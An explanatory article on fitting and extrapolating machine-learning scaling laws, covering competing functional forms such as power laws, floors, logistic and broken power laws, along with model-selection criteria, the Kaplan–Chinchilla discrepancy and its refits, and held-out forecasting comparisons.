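# When Competing Curves Fit Machine Learning Data Equally Well but Extrapolate Differently

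## How two curves can match the same data and part beyond it

Curve fitting means choosing an equation whose graph passes close to a set of measured points. Machine learning researchers do it mainly to plan and to forecast. They measure AI systems of several sizes or release dates, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate the result for a system not yet built. The observed range is the span of sizes or dates they measured, and extrapolation is using the curve outside that range. The functional form is the type of equation, before anyone sets its constants. Quite often, two or three functional forms fit the points about equally well but give different values outside the observed range, sometimes differing by a factor of ten or more in the quantity a decision depends on.

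### Loss and scale

The best-known curves of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower an error score called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 1.6 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in five. Training loss is measured on the text used for training, and validation loss on text kept out of training. Most scaling laws describe validation loss.

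Scale can mean the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) divide the process of making a scaling law into four stages: design a recipe for models of different sizes, train them, evaluate them, and fit a curve to the resulting pairs of scale and loss. The series of training runs is called a scaling ladder. Developers use the fitted curve to choose architectures and allocate compute, but Mlodozeniec and Frei think fitting has had much less scrutiny than the earlier stages.

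Villalobos (2023) reports in *Scaling laws literature review* that loss tends to pass through three regions over a wide enough range of scale. Very small models do no better than random guessing. Loss then falls steadily over a long stretch and finally levels off. Runs that all fall in the middle region show neither the bend where the steady decline begins nor the one where it ends.

### The forms that recur

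| Functional form | Equation | On logarithmic axes | Far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = A·x^(-a) | Straight line when both axes are logarithmic | Falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | y = E + A·x^(-a) | Nearly straight, then bends towards the horizontal | Levels off at E |
| Exponential growth | y = C·e^(rt) | Straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic | Doubles at fixed intervals without limit |
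| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(-r(t-m))) | Straight at first when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, then flat | Levels off at K |
| Smoothly broken power law, one break | y = E + b·x^(-c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁·f) | Two nearly straight stretches joined by a bend, if E is small | Follows the last slope down towards E |

Taking logarithms of the power law gives log y = log A - a·log x, so it plots as a straight line with slope -a on log-log axes. Each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by the same factor, however large the scale already is. With a = 0.1, the loss drops by about 21% each time.

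A loss of zero is implausible for most tasks, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, however much they have read. The floor E, or irreducible loss, represents the loss that remains. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, call the power law with a floor perhaps the most common model in the literature. Subtracting E from every loss puts the points back on a straight line, but this requires knowing E. A version for two kinds of scale, parameters N and tokens D, adds a second falling term and has five constants: E + A₁·N^(-a₁) + A₂·D^(-a₂).

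Exponentials are used mostly for growth over time. At growth rate r, the doubling time is ln(2)/r. A negative r gives exponential decay. Villalobos lists a 2022 result in which loss on at least some tasks fell exponentially with the amount of data rather than as a power law.

The logistic curve is S-shaped, with ceiling K and midpoint m. It solves the equation dy/dt = r·y·(1 - y/K). While y is small compared with K, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the curve grows almost exponentially. That factor shrinks as y approaches K, which slows the growth.

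The smoothly broken power law comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), who borrowed the idea from astrophysics. In the one-break version, c₀ is the first slope, d is the scale at which the slope changes, c₁ is the size of the change and f is how gradual it is. Each further break adds three constants. With no breaks, the equation reduces to the power law with a floor. With enough breaks, it can fit any smooth curve well, as Caballero and colleagues point out, so a close fit alone is rather weak evidence for the equation and doesn't show how well it forecasts.

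New forms are still being proposed. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, gives one for several kinds of scale that vary together. Researchers do not always choose a form by how well it fits. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), which studies the effect of training at lower numerical precision, notes that several forms are often reasonable and that earlier papers ultimately chose between them by how easy they were to interpret.

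### A worked example with falling loss

The curve 1 + 2.5·x^(-0.1) is a power law with a floor of 1, and the curve 3.5·x^(-0.0664) is a pure power law. The unit of x is arbitrary, and here it is one small training run. A hypothetical laboratory has runs from x = 1 to x = 100.

| Scale x | With floor | Pure power law | Power law relative to floor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | equal |
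| 10 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 0.6% higher |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2.58 | equal |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 5% lower |
| 1,000,000 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 14% lower |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 33% lower |

Within the observed range, the curves never differ by more than about 0.6%, and shifting the power law down by 0.3% would halve that difference. The curves stay this close because the floor only slightly changes the slope in this range. On logarithmic axes, the floored curve has a slope of -0.071 at x = 1 and -0.061 at x = 100, while the power law has a constant slope of -0.066. By x = 1,000,000, the floored curve's slope has flattened to -0.039, and the gap between the curves keeps growing.

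The gap between the curves looks larger when measured by the scale needed to reach a given loss. To reach a loss of 1.6, the power law requires about 130,000 units of scale and the floored curve about 1.6 million, twelve times as much. For a loss of 1.2, the figures are 10 million and 93 billion. The power law reaches a loss of 0.9 at a finite scale, but the floored curve never does. The gap is this large because the exponents are small. Loss falls so slowly with scale that a 1% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 16% difference in scale, and the differences compound.

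### The same problem with growth

For growth over time, the usual competing curves are the exponential and the logistic, which starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling, K. The ratio of the exponential to the logistic curve that began as that exponential is 1/(1 - y/K), where y is the logistic curve's height. The exponential is 1% higher when the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, 11% higher at 10%, twice as high at 50%, and ten times as high at 90%. The logistic takes a little over three of the original doubling times to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, so a trend can look exponential for years and then, about three doubling times later, be half what the exponential predicted. In practice the two are even harder to tell apart, because an exponential fitted to the early points will have a slightly lower growth rate, which absorbs part of the 11% gap.

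*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why a sigmoid's ceiling is hard to predict from early data. Early points carry a lot of information about the growth rate r but very little about the ceiling K. After the midpoint this reverses. The paper also constructs a harder case, a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows. Even infinitely many noise-free measurements below that height could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

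In both of the paper's historical examples, forecasters predicted that growth would level off too soon. They have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, but production was still rising when the paper appeared. An article of July 2020 predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections in total, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. This pattern is consistent with a warning in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, that fitting programs tend to flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, especially when the points are noisy. Someone who fits an exponential to the same points will instead overestimate growth if a ceiling exists.

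### Noise, parameters and form

At least three things can make an extrapolation wrong, and they respond to different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is noise in the points. Two training runs with the same recipe but different random starting values end at slightly different losses. Reuter and de Franca (2026) use the standard term, aleatoric uncertainty, for this noise in *Are you sure?*, a survey of uncertainty in equation fitting. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating runs, but more data will not remove it from the next run.

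Even if the functional form is right, the curve's constants (such as E, A and a) remain uncertain, because a limited number of noisy points narrows them only to a range, which can be wide. A higher floor with a steeper exponent may fit about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one. In a synthetic example from Mlodozeniec and Frei, two fits of the same form both have a fitting error within 1% of the lowest possible, but they differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss at 300 times the training range. Such near-optimal fits also occur on real learning curves. For one image model, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues drew five floored power laws with exponents from -0.24 to -0.40 that largely overlap on the data, and the best-fitting one did not extrapolate best.

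The form of the curve is also uncertain. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, calls this structural uncertainty and observes that analysts usually search the data for a single best structure, then proceed as if it were known to be correct. The final error bars therefore leave out the uncertainty that made the search necessary.

Ordinary error bars omit uncertainty about the curve's form, because every step in calculating them takes the form as given. The analyst fixes a form, finds the best constants, and estimates the noise from how far the points scatter around the curve. How quickly the fit worsens as the constants change determines their uncertainty. A confidence interval translates that uncertainty into a range for the curve's height. A prediction interval is wider because it adds the noise of a single new measurement. Both widen with distance from the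 data, so they look suitably cautious even though they omit uncertainty about the form. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states this limitation in the caption to a loss forecast, whose 90% band widens with distance but is conditional on the floor and the power-law model.

In the worked example, suppose the floored curve is the true one and a laboratory makes 21 runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from x = 1 to x = 100, each with a random error of about 1%. A pure power law fitted to those runs will typically give a 95% prediction interval of about 1.33 to 1.45 at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 1.63. The fit would show no sign of the problem, because the bend caused by the floor is less than one standard error.

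If the laboratory fits the floored form instead, the forecast interval reflects the uncertainty about the floor, but it is so wide that it is almost useless. Floors from 0 to about 1.8 fit within roughly two standard errors, and the corresponding forecasts run from 1.4 to 2.0. This is a small case of what Draper calls model expansion, which puts the rival forms inside one larger form. Doubt about the form then becomes doubt about a constant, which error bars can cover. This works only for alternatives that someone has thought to include, and the existing runs cannot reveal a sharp break beyond the largest one.

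Bootstrapping does not solve this problem. The analyst draws many random resamples of the data, refits the curve to each, and reports the spread of the results. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that this spread understates the uncertainty of a prediction because it includes uncertainty in the fit but not the scatter of new observations around it. The paper recommends fitting the curve to runs below a size cutoff, measuring its prediction errors on the runs above the cutoff, and using those errors to build the prediction interval. These errors include the effect of choosing the wrong functional form, but only up to the size of the largest run anyone has made.

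Averaging over several forms is another partial remedy. *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (2021) fits a quadratic and two exponential curves to the same measurements. The three mostly agree within the data and diverge beyond them. There, the interval for the average soon becomes wider than that of any single curve. But the average still depends on which models are included. Draper recounts that in the early 1980s a working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten leading models of the oil price. Under the group's main scenario, the models together implied about $39 a barrel for 1986, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. All ten models shared the scenario's assumptions, and one of the eleven scenarios the group had set aside was fairly close to what happened.

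### What AIC, BIC and cross-validation measure

Statisticians have standard scores for choosing between functional forms, and papers on scaling often cite them. These scores all account for the way a more flexible curve fits better even when the extra flexibility only follows the noise.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is -2·ln(Lmax) + 2k, where Lmax is the probability of the observed points under the best-fitting version of the form, called the likelihood, and k is the number of constants. Lower is better, so an extra constant has to reduce the first term by more than 2 to be worth including. AIC estimates how well each fitted form would predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 in 2k with the natural logarithm of the number of points, which penalizes constants more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more points. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding,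 Tarokh and Yang, 2018) explains that if the true form is among the candidates, the probability that BIC picks it approaches certainty as data accumulate. AIC lacks that guarantee but tends to predict well when every candidate is only an approximation.

Cross-validation compares the forms without a penalty formula. The analyst hides some points, fits each form to the rest, scores it on the hidden points, and repeats this with other points hidden. When one point is hidden at a time, the result approaches that of AIC in large samples.

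The "fresh data" in Ding and colleagues' account come from the same distribution as the sample, which here means more runs of the sizes already tried. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, says that AIC evaluates a fit on "new output data, but old input data". Cross-validation with randomly hidden points has the same limit, since almost every hidden point sits between points that the fit has used. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2018), in *Assessing Prediction Error at Interpolation and Extrapolation Points*, state that neither AIC and its variants nor ordinary cross-validation can assess the error at extrapolation points. BIC does not estimate prediction error, but it too uses the likelihood of the observed points. In the example with 21 runs, AIC would choose the pure power law roughly seven times in ten and BIC roughly eight times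 in ten, although the floored curve produced the data. Both criteria would be working as intended, because between x = 1 and x = 100 the power law is about as good and has one constant fewer.

Van Ommen derives a version of AIC that accounts for where the prediction will be made. Its penalty grows as that point moves away from the data, so it favours simpler forms there. This guards against wild swings in the prediction caused by poorly determined constants. However, the derivation assumes that the form being tested contains the truth, so it doesn't protect against a simple form that is wrong. In the 21-run example, it would favour the power law even more strongly than AIC does.

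*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compared curves for toy systems that accumulate rules over time, first on short runs and later on longer ones. By AIC, a stretched exponential scored best on 49% of the 213 short runs, a straight line on 22%, a power law on 16% and a log-normal curve on 13%. BIC gave a somewhat different split. The short runs could not determine the saturation constant of a power law with saturation, because they ended before the curve bent. On all five runs that lasted at least 200 rounds, the saturating form scored best.

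## What refitting the same data can settle

Refitting the published points takes fewer resources than any other way to investigate a disagreement between two curves, because it needs no new large training runs. It can show whether the disagreement comes from the data, the equation or a mistake in the fitting. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for the two best-known scaling laws for language models, which implied different model sizes for the same amount of training compute.

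### Two equations and two recommendations

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues related loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q

N₀, D₀, p and q are constants. The equation reduces to (N₀/N)^p, a pure power law in model size, when data is unlimited, and to (D₀/D)^q when model size is unlimited. The equation has no floor. Because the exponent q applies to the whole sum, the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of data.

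Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues used the five-constant form with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A₁·N^(-a₁) + A₂·D^(-a₂)

In this equation, a given increase in model size lowers the loss by the same amount regardless of how much data there is. Based on their results, Hoffmann's team trained a 70-billion-parameter model and named it Chinchilla. Most researchers now also use that name for the paper and the equation.

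Both teams wanted to know how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about C = 6·N·D operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the Chinchilla equation and minimizing the loss gives an optimal model size proportional to C^(a₂/(a₁+a₂)). Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and data should both grow as C^0.50, whereas Kaplan's team had recommended C^0.73 for model size and C^0.27 for data. With 100 times the compute, the model would be 29 times larger and train on 3.5 times as many tokens under the Kaplan rule, while both would grow tenfold under the Chinchilla rule. Developers followed each rule in turn and used a good deal of compute on models of the wrong size.

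Most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 seems to come from which parameters Kaplan's team counted and how small their models were, rather than from the equations. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed the Chinchilla equation was true and worked out what Kaplan's team would have measured. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings.

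Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models across that range, left embeddings out of the parameter counts, and fitted a power law to the best model size at each budget. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they put into the Chinchilla equation. Without embeddings, the true relation bends away from a power law, so the slope of a straight line through the small models does not hold for large ones. They also trained five tiny models as a check. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

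The two papers also disagreed about how fast loss falls with compute, again partly because of the missing floor. Kaplan's team found that loss falls as C^(-0.057), while in the Chinchilla equation the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(-0.178). On logarithmic axes, the slope of a curve with a floor is its exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. If the floor makes up two thirds of the loss, an exponent of 0.178 produces a slope of about 0.059, close to the Kaplan figure. Pearce and Song attribute the gap to this effect, the small models and the missing embeddings.

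Porian and colleagues (2024) found somewhat different causes. By Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, the gap came from how the papers counted operations, how long the warm-up at the start of training lasted, and whether the training settings suited each scale. Both explanations include counting. Pearce and Song found that changing the training schedule moved the exponent much less than changing how parameters were counted, though their models had fewer than five million parameters. How much each cause contributed is still somewhat open, but neither explanation requires a change to the Chinchilla equation.

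### A refit that found a mistake

Hoffmann's team had estimated the best allocation by three methods. They trained models of fixed size on varying amounts of data, compared models of different sizes at the same compute, and fitted the equation above to all the runs. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The fitted equation implied about 70. To outside readers, the mismatch looked like a sign that the equation had the wrong form.

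In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla scaling law to data they reconstructed from a figure in the original paper. They read model size and compute from each point's position, and loss from its colour, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs, and they set aside five that had very few tokens per parameter.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
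| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A₁ (model size) | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a₁ (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| A₂ (data) | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| a₂ (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

In the original fit, Hoffmann's program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the minimum. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains the paper's narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. The optimiser also stopped early on each bootstrap sample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values, making their spread look tiny. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

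The paper made the problem worse by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

With the fit corrected, all three methods agree on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their earlier disagreement is no longer a reason to doubt the equation's form. The correction also changes the forecast. At 10^26 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, the original constants give a loss of 1.80 and the refitted ones give 1.88. Under the refitted equation, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.80, because its floor is higher.

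Besiroglu and colleagues find that, for runs of 10^26 operations or more, even the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The agreement between methods is also weaker support than it looks, because Czech and colleagues (2026) later showed that the method of comparing models at equal compute can be biased, since it fits a parabola to a curve that isn't parabolic.

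Few scaling-law papers publish enough to be checked this way. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them, 45 of which give a quantified scaling law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 share analysis code, and 17 provide the measured scores or the trained models. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or operations, the choice that produced much of the Kaplan–Chinchilla gap. Twenty-three do not describe the optimisation, which is where the Chinchilla fit went wrong. Among papers that report the number of data points behind each fit, most used fewer than 50.

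### All the fits that are nearly as good

Besiroglu and colleagues found better constants than Hoffmann's team. Their refit does not show whether still better constants exist, or whether very different ones would do almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei set out to answer both questions for the standard Chinchilla procedure, which works like this:

1. For trial values of the five constants, compute the predicted loss of every run and take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses.
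2. Turn each difference into a penalty with the Huber function, which is half the square of the difference up to 0.001 and grows only linearly beyond that, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate. The average penalty is the fitting error.
3. Set up a grid of starting values for the constants. The original grid has 4,500 combinations.
4. From each starting point, let an optimiser move the constants downhill until the fitting error stops improving.
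5. Keep the constants with the lowest fitting error.

The fitting error can have several local minima, and the starting point determines which one the optimiser reaches, if it doesn't stop sooner. A denser grid of starting points usually helps, but on data from Meta's Llama 3 models, a grid of 32 found a better fit than one of 3,125. The procedure also gives no lower limit on the fitting error, so a researcher cannot tell how much the fit could still improve.

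Mlodozeniec and Frei replace the grid with branch and bound, which can rule out whole regions of constants at once. They rewrite each power-law term A·x^(-a) as C·r^s, where r = e^(-a), s = ln(x/x_min), x_min is the smallest x in the data, and C is the term's value at x_min. Raising E, C or r can then never lower the predicted loss of any run in the data.

That makes it easy to check a box, meaning a range of values for each constant. The lowest values in the box give the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest. If the predictions for a run lie between 2.9 and 3.1 and its measured loss is 3.3, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 0.2. Converting these minimum errors to penalties and adding them up over all runs gives a lower limit on the fitting error of every fit in the box. If this limit is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the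 search discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks the halves. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A variant of the search finds the range of forecasts among near-optimal fits. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest predicted loss at the target scale, discards any that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and divides the rest into smaller boxes. It stops when the box allowing the highest loss contains only near-optimal fits, within a small tolerance. The prediction at the corner of that box where predicted loss is highest is then an upper limit on the forecast of every near-optimal fit. The same search run for the lowest predicted loss gives the lower limit. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the range between these limits a prediction envelope.

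Their synthetic example, with its 74.6-fold gap in compute, shows how wide this band can be even when the optimisation is almost perfect. It fits power laws with a floor to ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. The two fits differ by less than 0.12% in fitting error, and the better one is provably within 0.02% of the minimum. With ten noisy points, such a small difference is no evidence for either fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the fits within 1% of the minimum error predict losses from 0.12 to 0.24.

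Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous, so it does not show how common such gaps are, but it does show a limit of the method. The points came from a power law with a break and no floor, whose formula gives a loss of 0.045 at the target scale, far below the envelope. The fitted equation can represent the change of slope only as the approach to a floor, so every near-optimal fit levels off too soon. The guarantee covers all good settings of that equation's constants, but not other equations.

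Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real scaling ladders, with between 81 and 149 runs each. Two consist of points that other researchers had read from figures in the Chinchilla and Llama 3 papers. On each ladder they fitted the Chinchilla equation by the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points, then looked for other constants in the same equation that fitted at least as well but gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differs between the two extreme fits by a factor of 14 on the narrowest ladder and 146 on the widest.

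Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The branch-and-bound search showed that the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so accepting any curve "at least as good as the standard fit" sometimes admitted poor fits. With this many runs, and assuming their errors are roughly independent, the data can hardly distinguish a fit 2% above the minimum from the best one, but they are clear evidence against a fit 180% above it. A better search would probably discard much of the band where the standard fit was near the upper end of that range, but keep most of it where the fit was near the lower end.

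Nobody has measured the part due to the data alone on these ladders. For the five-constant equation, exact envelopes at such small tolerances needed more computation than Mlodozeniec and Frei had available. They found the 14-fold and 146-fold gaps by local search, which may have missed more extreme fits, so the full range of fits as good as the standard one could be wider but not narrower. The range of fits close to the true minimum could be narrower.

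### Choosing between equations

*Scaling Laws for Precision* compares functional forms more openly than most papers do. Precision here means the number of bits used to store each number during training. Using fewer bits reduces the compute needed for training but raises the loss. The paper tries six ways of adding this effect to the Chinchilla equation and scores each by its R² on runs kept out of the fit. R² is the share of the variation in loss that the equation accounts for, and a perfect score is 1.

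| How low precision enters the equation | Fitted constants | R² on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| As fewer effective parameters and fewer effective tokens, fitted separately | 4 | 0.84 |
| As fewer effective parameters | 3 | 0.82 |
| As both, with shared constants | 3 | 0.79 |
| As a power law that multiplies model size | 2 | 0.75 |
| As fewer effective tokens | 3 | 0.74 |
| As a separate power-law term added to the loss | 2 | 0.71 |

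The paper adopts the effective-parameter form, which scores nearly as well as the best form and has one fewer constant, citing simplicity and interpretability. Those are sensible reasons to prefer one description of the data, but they aren't evidence about which equation will hold for larger models. The held-out scores help only a little there, since the main set of runs stops at 220 million parameters.

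How much the choice matters depends on the decision. The paper's best-known conclusion is that the ideal training precision, about 7 to 8 bits, is the same for every compute budget. If training compute is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits, then 1% more bits takes as much compute as 1% more parameters, so at the best allocation both must lower the loss by the same amount. In the effective-parameter form, bits and parameters affect the loss only through effective size, so whether the two reductions are equal depends only on the number of bits, not on the budget. The same argument works for effective tokens.

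With the separate power-law term, the ideal precision rises without limit as the budget grows, because that term has to shrink along with the others. The effective-token form, with an R² of 0.74, leads to the same kind of advice as the chosen form, while the separate term, with an R² of 0.71, leads to the opposite. The size of the difference in R² between two equations is therefore not a reliable guide to whether they recommend the same thing.

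### What a refit can rule out

A refit can sometimes exclude a whole family of equations, as well as correct constants. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the Chinchilla equation's assumption that the benefit of a larger model does not depend on the amount of data. They used the Farseer grid, a published set of 404 training runs with many combinations of model size and data. They fitted a small local surface around each point of the grid to estimate how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the number of tokens. This change must be zero everywhere for any equation that adds a model-size term to a data term, whatever the shape of the two terms. The estimates were non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that extra parameters help more when there is more data.

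This is fairly strong evidence against every additive equation on those runs, and it did not require a rival equation. Videau and colleagues then propose one:

L(N, D) = E + (A₁·N^(-a₁) + A₂·D^(-a₂))^k

This equation becomes the Chinchilla equation when k = 1 and Kaplan's when E = 0 and a₂ = 1, so it is an example of Draper's model expansion. On the Farseer runs, the fitted value of k is about 0.4, and the average error on randomly held-out runs falls from 0.77% to 0.41%.

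Some datasets can't distinguish the two forms. On the 245 points from the original Chinchilla paper, the additive and coupled equations fit almost equally well, with an R² of 0.993 each and average errors of 0.63% and 0.61%. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings partly explain why the coupling looks weaker in this data. Badly chosen settings can change how model size and the amount of data appear to interact, so even a clear result on one set of runs may not hold for another.

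Where the equations do differ, their recommendations diverge more the further they are extrapolated. Videau and colleagues extended their Farseer fits to 2×10^25 operations, about 5,000 times the largest run in the grid. The best ratio there is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive equation and between 20 and 40 under the coupled one. Two estimates they made from the local slopes, without either equation, also lie between 20 and 40, but those estimates are power laws extrapolated far beyond the data. On a separate grid that the team trained at Meta, the best ratio under the coupled equation rises with compute instead of falling.

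The floor is even harder to determine. When Videau and colleagues replace the additive equation with the coupled one, the fitted floor drops from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on their own runs. With k below 1, the falling part of the curve flattens more slowly, so it can fit bending that the additive equation can fit only with a higher floor. They do not take 0.03 to mean that loss can fall almost to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor.

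Refitting cannot recover that missing information. A better optimiser, a correct parameter count or an exact envelope can remove mistakes and show how much uncertainty remains within an equation. If two equations still match every run, only other evidence can show which is right, such as larger runs held out of the fit. The same applies to refits of the growth in AI task length, which is plotted against release date instead of model size.

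## Forecasting runs that were held back from the fit

In a held-out test, researchers fit each curve to the smaller runs only, then compare its forecasts with the larger runs they held back. This tests extrapolation directly, unlike cross-validation with randomly hidden points. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should test every scaling law this way, because most earlier papers had reported only the best-fitting constants. For the image model whose five fits largely overlapped, the best-fitting exponent was -0.24, but the one that forecast best was -0.40.

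They scored forecasts by the root mean squared log error (RMSLE):

RMSLE = √[(1/N)·Σ(ln yᵢ - ln ŷᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ is the measured value at a held-out point, ŷᵢ is the forecast and N is the number of held-out points. The logarithms make this a relative error, so predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 counts the same as predicting 0.100 when the truth is 0.099. An RMSLE of 0.05 means forecasts typically miss by about 5%, though squaring gives large misses extra weight.

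### The forms M1 to M4

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four functional forms and labelled them M1 to M4.

| Form | Equation | Fitted constants | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = A·x^(-a) | 2 | Power law |
| M2 | y = E + A·x^(-a) | 3 | Power law with a floor at E |
| M3 | y = A·(1/x + g)^a | 3 | Power law that levels off at A·g^a |
| M4 | (y - E)/(y₀ - y)^α = A·x^(-a) | 4 | Starts near y₀, falls, then levels off at E |

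Once x is well above 1/g, M3 approaches its floor faster than M2 does. The gap between M3 and its floor shrinks roughly as 1/x, while the gap for M2 shrinks as x^(-a), where a is usually well below 1.

M4, their own proposal, covers the early stage in which a model does little better than guessing. In its equation, y₀ is the error of a random guess. With α = 1, the predicted error is a weighted average of y₀ and the floor, and the weight on y₀ shrinks as scale grows. With α = 0, M4 reduces to M2. To show why the early stage matters, they trained a simple classifier on artificial data in which 20% of the labels were wrong, so the true floor was known to be 20%. M2 extrapolated well only when they left the smallest training sets out of the fit, while M4 extrapolated well with or without them.

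### Adding breaks

Caballero and colleagues entered the smoothly broken power law in the same contest. The version with n breaks multiplies one factor per break:

y = E + b·x^(-c₀)·∏ᵢ(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(-cᵢ·fᵢ)

As in the one-break version, c₀ is the first slope, and each break has a location dᵢ, a change in slope cᵢ and a gradualness fᵢ. The constant b sets the height of the curve. A positive cᵢ makes the curve steeper, and a negative one makes it flatter or turns it upward. Values of fᵢ near zero give a sharp corner.

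Unlike M1 to M4, this curve can rise as well as fall, so it can describe double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a model or dataset grows.

### The contest

The benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assembled contains 72 image tasks and 20 language tasks. For the image tasks, they trained six models on increasing numbers of images, then measured the error on four other datasets after showing each model 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. The language tasks include translation, next-token loss and question answering.

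The first two columns of results below show how often each form gave the best forecast, according to Caballero and colleagues. The last two show average RMSLE from *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That paper refitted the broken form on the image tasks and also tested all five forms on 192 other language-model curves.

| Form | Best on image tasks | Best on language tasks | Average error, image tasks | Average error, 192 language-model curves |
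|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3% | 10% | 0.105 | 0.073 |
| M2 | 4% | 5% | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| M3 | 10% | 10% | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| M4 | 14% | 0% | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Broken power law | 69% | 75% | 0.041 | 0.100 |

The broken form has by far the most wins, but its average error on the image tasks is only slightly lower than M4's, because many of its wins were narrow and some of its losses were large. On five of the six tasks that paired an image architecture called the MLP mixer with the Caltech101 dataset, its error was between 0.15 and 0.21, higher than the pure power law's. M4's score of 0% on language also understates how well it forecast. It came second, or tied for second, on 11 of the 20 language tasks, and on another it tied for first with M2, but only M2 was credited with the win.

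How the equation is fitted also affects the error. Caballero and colleagues list errors for the broken form that average about 0.032 on the image tasks. Lee and colleagues got 0.041 from the same equation on the same tasks.

The broken form did worst of the five on the 192 language-model curves, probably in part because an equation that can bend anywhere can also bend to follow noise near the end of the fitted range. It did much better on 16 curves that show double descent, with an average error of 0.047 against 0.091 for M4. This is a good reason to use the broken form when the data have already turned upward, but it is weaker support for using it everywhere.

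### The successor for several kinds of scale

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, again led by Caballero and published in May 2026, extends the broken form to several quantities that vary together, such as model size, dataset size and training steps. A break now occurs where a product of powers of these quantities reaches a fixed value, so a larger dataset can change the model size at which the break appears. Separate terms represent the limit each quantity sets alone, and others account for the higher error when a model overfits or has a badly chosen learning rate.

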